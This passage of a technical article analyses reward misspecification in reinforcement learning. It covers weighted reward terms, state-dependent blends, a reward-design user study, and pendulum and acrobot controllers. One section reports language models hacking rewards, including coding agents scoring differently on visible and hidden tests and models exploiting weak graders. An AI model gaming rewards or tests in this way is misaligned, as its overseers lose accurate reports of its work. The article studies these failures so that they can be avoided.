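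In one traffic task, the true goal was to keep commuting times and accelerations low, but the reward replaced commuting time with average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a motorway, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road, which kept the other traffic fast but left the car's passengers stuck.

Four of the nine rewards had the right terms with the wrong weights, which is the error closest to a badly tuned sum of physical terms. Only one of these four, which penalised lane changes too little, was among the five failures. In another, which penalised jerky movement too little in the Atari game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. More capability did not always hurt, since larger networks generally flew better and scored more points when the flawed reward for the Atari game favoured surviving while firing few shots.

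In the production-line arm example, the true reward can collapse without a sudden change in what the agent optimises. Suppose the arm picks up every part and then keeps holding it at each step with a fixed probability. The designer's reward for holding is still 1.

| Probability of holding on | Average reward in training | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
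| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

Training reward rises with each row of the table. Most of the harm comes near the end, when the agent goes from usually holding on to always holding on. A weaker learner that never became that consistent would look fairly safe.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested for this pattern in small artificial environments such as grids and trees. They optimised a flawed reward with increasing pressure and found that the true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of experiments. They explain this by extending the triangle argument to shapes with many corners. Optimisation at first improves both rewards, then reaches an edge and may follow it towards a corner where the true reward is lower. The fall was less severe for agents that gave little weight to distant rewards, which fits the limit's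 dependence on γ. Stopping early prevented every fall, provided the designer knew how far apart the two rewards could be, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, an agent that knows its environment and perfectly optimises a fixed, flawed reward for outcomes does far worse than an agent that knows nothing. Causing serious harm takes skill, and an untrained humanoid robot, for example, just falls over. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives good outcomes.

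In recent experiments with language models, more capable models did not always exploit flawed rewards more. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding agents had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests, though the gaps never reached zero. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that larger models exploited the reward less, but its largest model still did so at a rate of 11.9% under the better reward design. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), exploitation of a weak automatic grader grew at a comparable rate in models of three sizes, even though the larger ones produced better answers overall. These results may not carry over to physical control, because language models learn about what people want during earlier training and a pendulum controller does not.

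Sudden failures also occur in language models. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in one environment, no visible exploitation appeared below a certain model size. Pan and colleagues had cautioned that such changes come with little warning, but *SimHack* (2026) uses simulated training to predict when exploitation will begin. Its predictions held up across changes in model size and learning rate well enough to rank training set-ups by risk, though they did not reproduce every detail of a full run.

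## What a fixed weighted sum of reward terms can and cannot express

Designers usually combine several physical reward terms by multiplying each by a fixed weight and adding the results. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes such sums as by far the most popular way to turn several objectives into one in a Markov decision process. When the terms enter the reward directly rather than through a potential, their weights help determine which policy is optimal. A designer can therefore choose sensible terms and still misspecify the goal by weighting them badly, and some goals do not correspond to any set of weights.

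### Weights as exchange rates

In the earlier swing-up example, the pendulum received 1 for every step upright and lost λ times the squared torque at every step. At λ = 0.1, one step upright offsets 10 units of squared torque. The weight is an exchange rate between quantities with no common unit, so its meaning depends on the units used. If the software reports torque in newton-centimetres instead of newton-metres, the full torque of 2 becomes 200, and its penalty rises from 0.4 to 4,000 per step. To keep the same trade-off, the designer has to divide λ by 10,000.

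The length of the control step also matters, and a mistake in it is harder to notice. Suppose an engineer halves the step length, so that the same swing-up takes 200 steps instead of 100, but leaves λ at 0.1. Hanging motionless gives a return of 0 in every row below.

| Set-up | Discounted task reward | Discounted squared torque | Return of swing-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original steps, γ = 0.99 | 36.6 | 253.6 | 11.2 |
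| Half steps, γ = 0.99 | 13.4 | 346.4 | −21.2 |
| Half steps, γ = √0.99 | 73.0 | 505.9 | 22.4 |
| Half steps, γ = √0.99, task reward of 100 paid once | 36.6 | 505.9 | −14.0 |

If γ stays at 0.99, the agent discounts the future twice as fast in real time, and hanging still becomes the better policy. Changing γ to √0.99, about 0.995, restores the original trade-off because both totals roughly double. That correction fails if the task reward is a single reward of 100 on the first upright step. With the original step length, this reward has the same discounted value as the stream of ones, 36.6. With half-length steps and the corrected γ, the effort penalty roughly doubles but the value of the single reward does not, so hanging is again the better policy. The designer can avoid this by multiplying every per-step term, but not the single reward, by the step length.

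How much a reward term influences behaviour depends on how much its weighted total differs between the available policies, so its weight alone does not show its influence. Suppose a walking robot incurs a torque penalty of 90 per second for holding itself up, and 95 to 100 per second when it walks, depending on the gait. The penalty may be the largest number in the training log, but only the difference of up to 5 per second between gaits affects which gait is selected.

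When two reward terms measure the same thing, their weights add up. If a pendulum reward already has a penalty of φ², where φ is the lean from upright, a designer might add a penalty of 1 − cos φ for lost height. For small leans, the new penalty is about φ²/2, so the total penalty for leaning rises by half. The effort penalty keeps its weight but has only two thirds of its former influence relative to leaning.

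### Which compromises a weighted sum can select

The expected return of a weighted sum of reward terms is the same weighted sum of the terms' separate expected returns. With two terms, one can plot each policy as a point, with its expected return on one term along the horizontal axis and on the other along the vertical. For given positive weights, points with the same total lie on a straight line, and higher totals lie on parallel lines further up and to the right. The optimal policy is the last point the line touches as it moves in that direction. That point always lies on a rubber band stretched around all the points, never inside it.

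Suppose a warehouse robot can make deliveries or inspect shelves. If it only delivers, it makes 10 deliveries and 0 inspections an hour, or (10, 0). If it only inspects, it scores (0, 10). If it does both, it loses time driving between the two areas and scores (4, 4). The designer wants at least 3 of each every hour, which only the third policy achieves.

With a weight of w on deliveries and 1 − w on inspections, the three policies total 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. The larger of the first two totals is always at least 5, so no w between 0 and 1 makes the third policy optimal. Two negative weights could make it the best of these three, but they would penalise both kinds of work, so a robot that did nothing would score higher still. If the third policy scored (6, 6) instead, it would be optimal for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

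The third policy is still Pareto-optimal among the three, meaning no other policy does at least as well on both scores and better on one. A designer who tunes the weights by watching the robot would see it switch directly from only delivering to only inspecting at w = 0.5.

The arm that sags under its load shows the same effect in a physical reward. Every sag between 0° and 45° is an efficient compromise between effort and precision, and if the precision term is squared error, each is optimal for some ratio of the weights. For example, a sag of 3° is optimal when the weight on squared error is about 19 times λτ₀², where τ₀ is the torque needed at the target.

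Replacing the squared error with a bell-shaped precision term of height 1 and width 0.1 radians changes the result. As the designer raises the effort weight from zero, the best sag grows to only about 0.6°, then jumps to almost 45° when λτ₀² passes about 1.01. At that angle the arm hangs nearly straight down and needs almost no torque. No effort weight makes a 3° sag optimal, because the trade-off curve for the bell-shaped term bends inwards along part of its length, whereas the curve for squared error bulges outwards throughout.

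Replacing the weighted sum with a threshold rule does not always solve the problem. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a small example with two successive decisions, in which the agent should be as fast as possible while reaching a required level on another objective. The intended policy lies in a concave part of the Pareto front, so no weighted sum selects it. A learner that applied the threshold at each decision also failed to find it, and chose a policy with a worse average outcome. The agent received zero reward before the second decision whichever route it took, so its rewards did not reflect the risk it had already run.

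Weights cannot select every compromise, but raising one weight while holding the others fixed never lowers the optimal policy's return on that term. Suppose policy A is optimal before the change and policy B is optimal after it. Only the extra weight on that term can change how the two policies rank, so B's return on the term must be at least as high as A's. If a designer raises a weight and the trained agent's return on that term falls, the agent has probably not reached the optimum.

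### What randomising changes

The warehouse robot could toss a coin each hour to decide whether to deliver or inspect for the whole hour. Its average score would be (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both counts. Mixing policies in this way makes the set of achievable average scores convex, so (4, 4) is no longer efficient if the designer allows random choices and cares only about averages.

This holds generally. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that the scores achievable with randomised policies form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. Every efficient point on such a shape is optimal for some set of positive weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that mixtures of neighbouring policies on the outer edge are enough, since no policy can improve on them in every objective. According to *Computing the Exact Pareto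 Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a mixture of at most K deterministic policies can reach any efficient point when there are K objectives.

But the designer may not want an average. The coin-tossing robot never makes 3 deliveries and 3 inspections in the same hour. An arm could also hold its load within 0.6° of the target in 91% of episodes and let it hang in the others. On average it would use the same effort as an arm that always sags by 3°, and score 0.90 on the bell-shaped precision term instead of 0.76, but hardly anyone would prefer the first arm. If the requirement applies to every run, randomising does not remove the dent.

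Even when only averages matter, weights that make a mixture optimal also make other behaviours optimal. At w = 0.5, the coin-tossing robot, the robot that only delivers and the robot that only inspects all have a total of 5, so a learner may return any of them. At w = 0.51, the robot should always deliver. A designer who wants an average of at least 3 of each can therefore choose weights that allow this behaviour or weights that rule it out, but none that require it.

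*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the tie includes every possible policy. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It should spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two moves with equal probability solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

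Suppose the agent receives 1 for each step at the base and a fixed weight for each step in a region. If both weights are below 1, the optimal policy returns to the base after every visit. It then spends half its time at the base, which leaves only half for the regions, and they need two thirds. If either weight is above 1, the agent should stay permanently in the region with the higher weight. If one weight is exactly 1 and the other is lower, the agent should never visit the region with the lower weight. The required policy is optimal only when both weights are 1, and then every other policy is optimal too, because they all earn exactly 1 per step.

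Weights that change while the agent operates can solve this problem. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method, the weight on a region rises when the agent has spent too little time there and falls when it has spent more than enough. The agent observes the current weights and acts accordingly. They prove that the agent's behaviour meets the requirements in the long run and is close to optimal, provided some policy can exceed the requirements by a margin. The solution comes from continually switching between policies, so freezing the weights at their last values would lose the solution.

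### How designers choose weights

Suitable weights may exist but be hard to find. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested this with an agent that had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden ground 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. The researchers gave each requirement its own penalty and tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, so the search takes 7 training runs for one requirement, 49 for two and 343 for all three.

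None of the 343 runs produced a policy that met all the requirements and also performed well. Suitable weights may still exist, since they could lie between the values tested, or training could have failed at weights whose optimal policy was good. The experiment also shows how quickly the computation needed for a search grows with the number of terms.

The weights are hard to balance because some terms are easier to satisfy than the task. For instance, a pendulum that never moves incurs no effort penalty. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) separates terms that help an agent learn the task from terms that constrain how it behaves, and identifies the main difficulty as learning the task without exploiting the constraint terms.

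Most designers adjust the reward, train an agent and look at the result. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had written a reward function in the past year, half of them most recently for a robotics task. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error. Thirteen had changed the reward because learning had plateaued at an unsatisfactory level, and seven because the agent had found a loophole.

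To see what this process produces, the researchers used Hungry Thirsty, a small simulated world in which an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step there is a 10% chance that thirst returns. The true goal is to be not hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. The designer sets four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The reward is therefore a weighted sum of four yes-or-no terms, exactly one of which applies at each step.

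Thirty people from four US universities took part, including 17 doctoral students and 7 advanced undergraduates. Each had about an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. A reward of 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise matches the goal exactly, and any of the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the participants shaped the reward, and on average they tried 4.1 versions.

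Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward, without relying on a trained agent, and checked whether it did as well on the true goal as the best policy for the plain reward. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% of the participants had submitted a reward that failed to describe the task in at least one layout. These rewards failed because their best policies were wrong for the task, which no learning algorithm could have fixed.

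One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and gave them rewards of 1 and −1. Being hungry but not thirsty received 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry received −0.35. The optimal policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, even though the ranking of the four conditions looks sensible.

A rough calculation shows that the agent earns more by staying at the water than by travelling to food nine steps away, the greatest distance on the smaller grid. On an ideal trip, it earns 0.3 for each of the nine steps to the food, 1 for each of about ten steps of eating before thirst returns, and −1 for each of the nine steps back. That averages about 0.13 per step, compared with 0.3 for staying at the water. Real trips earn less, because the agent often becomes thirsty before it reaches the food.

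The participant had compared the conditions one at a time, without considering how long the agent could stay in each. Most of the others did the same. When describing their reasoning, 83% mentioned judging how good each condition was, but only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. The mistake resembles the one in the production-line example, where confusing reward with value stopped deliveries.

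### Rewards fitted to one learning algorithm

A reward can also describe the task correctly but work well only with the algorithm its designer used. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it outperforms some alternative in the learning set-up used to design it but does worse than that alternative across a wider range of set-ups.

They first trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 different rewards in Hungry Thirsty, ten agents for each, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the true goal during training. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because ten agents give an uncertain estimate of how good a reward is.

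The most extreme cases recurred in a repeat with 1,000 new agents. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Its agents averaged about 94,000 steps not hungry over all of training at a discount factor of 0.8, and about 13,000 at 0.99. Apart from a constant, this reward only adds 1.1 in the most desirable condition, so its optimal policy should be close to the intended one at either discount factor. The difference therefore probably comes from learning.

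A second experiment compared four algorithms on 107 participant-written rewards that described the task correctly in the easier layouts. For five of the six pairs of algorithms, the rankings of the rewards were weakly correlated or uncorrelated. The exception was PPO and A2C, another method that adjusts the policy directly, with a correlation of 0.25. Both performed best with the plain reward. Under another reward, agents trained with DDQN, a variant of DQN, spent an average of about 139,000 steps not hungry, compared with about 15,000 for A2C.

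Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easier layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted it by the study's measure. This figure is less firm than the 53% with invalid rewards, because a participant counted as overfitting if any reward they had tried and rejected clearly beat the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. For someone who tried four rewards, that meant nine comparisons, any one of which was enough to count. The measure also did not take into account which algorithm the participant had chosen.

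These results come from one grid world, so the percentages may not carry over to robots, but the causes of the errors are not specific to grids. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to state the problem and one as a setting of the learning algorithm. Researchers can then use the first to compare algorithms and judge the trained agent.

### Two weighted rewards for language models

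Weighted sums are also common in training language models, and two reports from July 2026 show the difference between a bad reward and a failed attempt to maximise a reward. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Automated checks scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on syntax, readability and fidelity to a reference diagram, and invalid diagrams received −1.

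Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.926 on syntax with equal weights, but 0.662 when syntax had 60% of the weight. The last column below applies the 60/20/20 weights to both models' valid diagrams.

| Weights used in training | Syntax | Readability | Fidelity | Total at 60/20/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 0.861 |
| 60% on syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 0.684 |

The model trained with equal weights scores higher on the syntax-heavy reward than the model trained on that reward. When invalid diagrams count as −1, the gap widens, and the two models score 0.81 and 0.32 respectively. The low syntax score is therefore a failure of training to find a better policy that was clearly attainable, not a result of optimising the reward.

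Rombach and colleagues suggest a reason, which they did not test. Their algorithm generates four diagrams for each description and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all four have nearly the same syntax score and syntax dominates the reward, comparing them provides little useful information.

The results don't fully support the abstract's claim that equal weights consistently outperform targeted ones. With the larger Qwen 2.5 14B, extra weight on syntax made no significant difference to syntax, while extra weight on readability improved readability at the expense of syntax. Without the usual preliminary training on example diagrams, Llama scored 0.664 on syntax with equal weights and 0.769 with the syntax-heavy reward, though the latter produced only 26 valid diagrams out of 105. Two separately programmed versions of the same equal-weight reward ended 0.057 apart on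 syntax, so small differences between weightings mean little. The fall from 0.926 to 0.662 is much larger, but it comes from one training run.

The second report describes a reward that may actually have favoured the wrong behaviour. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward was a score for the answer's correctness plus a bonus for basing it on the retrieved text, minus penalties for tool calls, repeated searches and malformed commands. All five terms applied whether or not the answer was right.

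Around step 500 of training, the model's answers exactly matched the correct ones on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to about 19.9%. If the training and held-out questions are comparable, the less accurate policy received the higher reward, so the fault is in the reward rather than the optimisation.

That does not prove that the optimal policy is inaccurate, because an agent that answered correctly and also earned the other reward terms would score higher than either version. But the relative weights on correctness and tool calls could make a wrong answer optimal for some questions, if the searches needed to find the right one lower the total reward more than a correct answer raises it. Verma does not work out the optimal policy.

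A separate failure followed at step 1,302, when the model's outputs became so long that the software cut them off. In the results table, the training score collapses at that point, but according to the surrounding text, the reward was still rising. If the table is right, the optimisation failed. Doubling the permitted length did not prevent another collapse at step 1,416. Verma blames the structure of the reward for both, but a later run with the same kind of ungated sum did not collapse, though its results were worse than the main version's.

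The accuracy figures may also be unreliable. Two evaluations of a later version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma has not resolved this discrepancy, which is about as large as the reported decline.

To address this, Verma multiplied the four other terms by a number that depends on the correctness score, from 0 for a completely wrong answer to 0.73 for a completely right one. A completely wrong answer therefore no longer earns the bonus for using retrieved text. But the multiplication also removes the penalties for such an answer, so when the agent is going to get a question completely wrong anyway, extra tool calls don't reduce its reward.

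## Reward weights that depend on the state

Verma's correction makes the weights on four reward terms depend on how correct the answer is. Designers of physical controllers sometimes similarly make the weights depend on the machine's state, so that one term dominates far from the target and another dominates close to it.

The pendulum shows why someone might want reward weights that depend on the state. Suppose the reward at every step is the earlier energy score, which is 1 at 20 joules. With 20.1 joules, the pendulum keeps rotating and crosses the top at about 0.45 radians per second, but it still scores 0.995. The energy reward therefore hardly distinguishes this rotation from balancing.

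A precision term on angle and speed would distinguish the two, but it penalises the speed the pendulum needs during the swing-up. *Predictive Coding for Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2019) reports that a pendulum agent trained on plain distance to the target state slowed down too early. Training was much faster with a learned distance that depended mainly on angle, because the agent first learned to swing up and only later to brake. The obvious compromise is to reward energy far from the top and precision near it.

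### Blending two rewards

The general form is

r = (1 − α(s)) r_energy + α(s) r_precision

where α(s) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the state s. In the threshold form, α jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary, such as 30° from upright. In the smooth form, it rises gradually. For example, an S-shaped curve centred on 30° might give α = 0.12 at 40°, 0.5 at 30° and 0.88 at 20°.

With a smooth α, a tiny movement can't cause a large change in reward, which usually makes the value of nearby states easier for a neural network to learn. But smoothing does not remove a difference in level between the two terms. For a small movement towards the target, the change in the blended reward is approximately

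(1 − α) × (change in r_energy) + α × (change in r_precision) + (r_precision − r_energy) × (change in α)

If both terms increase as the agent approaches the target, the first two parts are positive. The third part comes only from the blending, and it is negative wherever the precision term is smaller than the energy term. If it outweighs the other two, moving towards the target lowers the agent's reward, even though each term alone would increase.

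### The state just outside the switch

Three states are enough to show the failure. The agent can be far from the goal, at the boundary of the goal region or at the goal, and it can stay in any of these states. The table gives the reward per step.

| Reward | Far | Boundary | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy term | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Precision term | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0 | 4.5 | 6 |
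| Precision at the goal, energy elsewhere | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Smooth blend (α = 0, 0.5, 1) | 0 | 4.5 | 2 |

The goal is the best state under either term alone, and under any sum of the two with fixed positive weights. Switching to the precision term at the goal makes the boundary best. With γ = 0.99, staying at the boundary forever has a discounted return of 800, while staying at the goal has a return of 200. The smooth blend narrows the gap, but the boundary is still best. With α = 1 at the goal, α at the boundary would have to exceed 6/7 (about 0.86) for the goal to have the higher return.

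Common choices of reward can produce this failure in the pendulum. Suppose the agent receives the energy score, which is at most 1, when the pendulum is more than 30° from upright, and minus the squared angle when it is closer. Perfect balance then has a reward of 0. If the pendulum swings freely with just under 18.7 joules, it turns back just before the 30° boundary, and the agent receives about 0.93 at every step. The agent therefore gets more reward by never entering the region where the designer asked for precision.

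### Matching the levels

One repair is to add a constant to the precision term so that the two terms are equal at the boundary where the reward switches between them. There the energy term is 8 and the precision term is 1, so the constant is 7. The reward at the goal is then 2 + 7 = 9, and the three rewards are 0, 8 and 9. Any constant above 6 would make the goal the best state.

However, the reward of 9 at the goal is only slightly higher than the 8 at the boundary. Suppose the agent can't reliably stay at the goal and spends the rest of its time far away, where the reward is 0. It then needs to be at the goal more than 8/9 of the time (89%) to get a higher average reward than an agent that waits at the boundary. With a constant of 28, the reward at the goal is 30, and 27% of the time is enough.

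In a real machine, the boundary includes many states. The pendulum can cross 30° at many speeds, and the energy score differs between them, so no single constant matches the reward levels at every crossing. A designer can choose a constant large enough that every state inside the region gives more reward than any state outside. In the pendulum example, the squared angle is at most 0.27 within 30° of upright, so adding 1.3 is enough. If the precision term also penalises speed, it has no lower limit, so the designer has to cap the penalty.

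As with the direct energy bonus, this repair fails if reaching the goal ends the episode, because the agent then collects 9 once but would collect 800 by staying at the boundary.

### Blending potentials

Blending potentials is safer when the energy and precision terms are only guidance. The designer first combines the two into one potential,

Φ(s) = (1 − α(s)) Φ_energy(s) + α(s) Φ_precision(s)

and then pays γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) on top of the task reward. Since α depends only on the state, Φ does too, and the theorem of Ng and colleagues applies whatever the shape of α. With Φ set to 0 wherever an episode ends, even the badly matched values 0, 8 and 2 leave the optimal policy unchanged.

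The order of these two operations matters. Suppose a designer instead calculates a shaping reward from each potential and then blends the rewards, using α for the state the agent is leaving. The potentials are the table's first two rows, with α = 1 only at the goal and γ = 0.99. Moving from the boundary to the goal earns 0.99 × 10 − 8 = 1.9 under the energy potential, while moving back loses only 2 − 0.99 × 1 = 1.01 under the precision potential. An agent that starts at the boundary and keeps moving back and forth forever collects a discounted total of about 45 in shaping reward, while one that moves to the goal and stays there collects −0.08. If the task reward is 1 for each step that ends at the goal, staying still gives a slightly higher total return, but if that reward is below about 0.91, moving back and forth gives the higher return.

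Matching the levels is useful for potentials too, because it affects learning. When Φ is 8 at the boundary and 2 at the goal, the shaping reward is −6.02 for stepping into the goal and −0.08 for waiting at the boundary. An agent that has just begun to learn would therefore tend to avoid the goal. Raising Φ at the goal to 9 makes the shaping reward for that step +0.91.

Like any potential, a blended one can't add a requirement, such as staying within 1° of upright, that the task reward lacks.

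### A staged reward for a double pendulum

A more elaborate design comes from the 2023 AI Olympics, a robotics competition in which controllers had to swing up and balance a double pendulum using only one motor. The pendulum is called a pendubot if the motor drives the shoulder (the joint at the fixed pivot) and an acrobot if it drives the elbow (the joint between the two links).

Zhang, Sathuluri and Zimmermann (2023), in *Solving the swing-up and balance task for the Acrobot and Pendubot*, trained a soft actor-critic policy for the swing-up and left the balancing to a linear-quadratic regulator. That regulator works only from states near the top, its region of attraction, so the learned policy has to reach that region slowly enough for the regulator to take over. The reward at each step has these parts:

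| Part | When it applies | Pendubot | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared angle errors (shoulder, elbow) | Always | −8, −5 | −10, −10 |
| Squared speeds of the two joints | Always | −0.1 each | −0.2 each |
| Squared torque | Always | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| Height bonus | Tip above 80% of full height | +500 | +500 |
| Region bonus | Inside the regulator's region | +10,000 | +10,000 |
| Speed penalty | A joint at 8 rad/s or more | None | −10,000 per joint |

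This design adds terms near the target instead of replacing one with another, so it avoids the drop in the boundary example. The jumps in reward are also large enough to outweigh the squared terms. In physical units, an acrobot with both angles as far from the target as possible and both joints turning at 20 radians per second loses about 357 per time step from the squared terms, less than the height bonus of 500.

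The height bonus creates a different problem, because the agent can collect it while passing the top. By a rough calculation, a straight acrobot rotating steadily at 10 radians per second is above the height line for about a fifth of each turn and earns an average bonus of about 102 per step. The squared terms subtract about 53, leaving 49, compared with −99 for hanging still. An agent that has learned to spin but has not yet found the region bonus has no immediate reason to slow down.

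Zhang and colleagues added the speed penalty to stop such spinning, and needed it only for the acrobot. The penalty for a single step above the limit is twenty times the height bonus. Rotation below 8 radians per second avoids this penalty, so the region bonus still has to make stopping worthwhile. It does for an agent that can reach the region, because the reward for each step there exceeds 10,000.

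Agents also learn to rotate continuously when the reward has no threshold. Gillen, Molnar and Byl (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning And Local Control For The Acrobot Swing-up*, used only the height of the acrobot's tip as the reward. They report that standard algorithms often earned fairly high rewards by keeping the second link vertical while the first rotated constantly. With equal links and steady rotation, this earns half the maximum reward. Their method kept the same reward in every state but switched controllers. A neural network learned to predict whether a hand-designed regulator could balance the acrobot from the current state, and the regulator took over when the network predicted that it could. The method balanced the acrobot from every starting position in their test grid. The comparison favours their method, as they acknowledge, because the other algorithms had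 to learn balancing from scratch.

### The printed inequality for the region

The formula for the region bonus in the paper by Zhang and colleagues has its inequality the wrong way round. The regulator assigns each state x a cost-to-go, the total future cost of bringing the machine from x to the upright target x_g. It has the form

(x − x_g)ᵀ S (x − x_g)

where S is a matrix that the regulator's design supplies. This cost is 0 at the target and grows with distance from it, so the region of attraction consists of states whose cost is below some limit ρ. The paper prints the condition for the bonus as "≥ ρ". Taken literally, that would pay 10,000 per step for hanging at the bottom and nothing for reaching the region.

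According to the paper's text, the agent receives the bonus within the region. *Reinforcement Learning for Athletic Intelligence*, the competition organisers' report by Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, gives the same description. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, which built the machine, uses the condition xᵀSx < ρ in its software guide, *Region of Attraction (RoA) estimation*. A conference poster by Zhang repeats the printed "≥". The error is probably only in the formula, because the trained agents swung up and entered the region in simulation, which would be hard to explain if the code had used "≥". But anyone who copies the formula will train an agent to stay away from the target.

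### What the staged reward achieved

In simulation, the pendubot swung up in 0.65 seconds and the acrobot in 2.06 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found tuning the reward time-consuming. The machine also oscillated heavily when the regulator took control, until they raised the control rate from 100 to 500 times per second.

Results on the real machine were much worse. According to Wiebe and colleagues, the pendubot succeeded in four of its ten runs and the acrobot never swung up. A rival method that learned on the hardware succeeded in every run on both. Zhang and colleagues had trained only in simulation, so the reward did not necessarily cause the gap. They list delays, inaccurate torque and modelling errors as difficulties, and suspect that jerky torque caused many of the failures. The reward did little to prevent jerky torque, because it has no term for changes in torque and penalises the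 full torque of 5 N·m by only 0.0025 per step.

The reward also worked with an algorithm its designers had not tuned it for. *Team TUDarmstadt* (2023), a rival entry based on DQN, adopted it because it worked better than the team's own reward. That entry also reached the hardware stage but failed to transfer to the real machine. A later entry, *AI Olympics challenge with Evolutionary Soft Actor Critic* (2024), used a learned policy for both swing-up and balancing and reports beating all the baselines, so handing over to a regulator is not essential.

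### A speed penalty that switches on near the top

Truong, Nguyen and Doan (2026), in *Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems*, used a gentler threshold. Their testbed, TAG, has a pendulum mounted on a tilting board. A second controller steers a marble through a maze on the same board. The pendulum swings freely from the end of a horizontal arm, and its only motor turns the arm. The pendulum's controller has to swing it up and balance it while the board moves.

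The agent minimises a cost at each step. Let u be the cosine of the pendulum's angle from true vertical, so u = 1 upright and −1 hanging down. The main terms are

(1 − u) + 0.005 × (motor command)² + 0.002 × (arm speed)² + 0.01 × (pendulum speed)², with the last term only if u > 0.5

Further terms penalise an off-centre arm, abrupt command changes and arm rotation large enough that it could damage the cable. A bonus rewards stable balance.

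The condition u > 0.5 holds when the pendulum is within 60° of upright, so the last term leaves the pendulum free to build up speed lower down. Truong and colleagues chose this threshold so that one reward could cover both swing-up and balancing, without separate controllers.

When the pendulum comes within 60° of upright, the cost jumps by 0.01 times its squared speed. An idealised pendulum 10 cm long, with g = 10 m/s² and just enough energy to coast to the top, crosses 60° at 10 radians per second, so the speed penalty adds 1.0 to an upright error of 0.5. The total doesn't fall below 0.5 again until the pendulum is within about 34° of upright, about 12 control steps later. An agent that considered only the next step would therefore have a reason to stay more than 60° from upright.

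Over a longer horizon, the jump matters little. With 5-millisecond steps, the speed penalties for the whole climb from 60° add up to about 11. A pendulum that swings forever to just short of 60° has an average upright error of about 1.12 per step, while a balanced one has an error of 0. Balancing therefore makes up for the speed penalties after about 10 steps, even without the stability bonus. The boundary example fails because the goal gives less reward than the boundary, whereas here the extra penalty disappears once the pendulum is at rest.

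A smooth weight would reduce the jump. If the weight on the speed penalty rose linearly from 0 at u = 0.5 to its full value at u = 1, the combined cost in the same climb would peak at about 0.56 instead of 1.5. But the penalty would also be weaker in the outer part of the region, where the agent might need to start braking.

The cable limit is another state-dependent term. A gradual penalty starts when the arm has turned 270°, and at 330° the episode ends with a penalty of 10. If the reward is minus the cost, a hanging pendulum loses 10 in five steps from its upright error alone. An agent that can't yet swing the pendulum up might do better by running into the limit, unless the gradual penalty on the way is large enough to deter it. Truong and colleagues do not report this behaviour, and say they intended the limit as a backstop that the arm would rarely reach.

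The policy learned entirely in simulation, progressing from easier to harder board movements. In tests of 500 episodes per condition with a 5-millisecond delay, it succeeded in 98.6% of episodes with a stationary board and 85.8% with the fastest movement in two directions. With a 10-millisecond delay, these rates fell to 97.4% and 71.8%. On the real machine, the pendulum stayed within 10° of its upright reference about 99.5% of the time, both in a 162-second recording with the board still and in a 338-second recording with it moving.

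These results show that an agent can learn from a reward with such a threshold, but Truong and colleagues did not train a comparison policy with the speed penalty always on or always off, so how much the threshold helped is unknown. The gradual training and the variation of friction, delay and other properties in simulation could account for much of the success.

### Rewards that keep a record

All the weights so far depend only on the current state, so an agent that leaves a rewarded region and comes back can collect the same reward again. A designer can prevent this by recording which stages the agent has reached.

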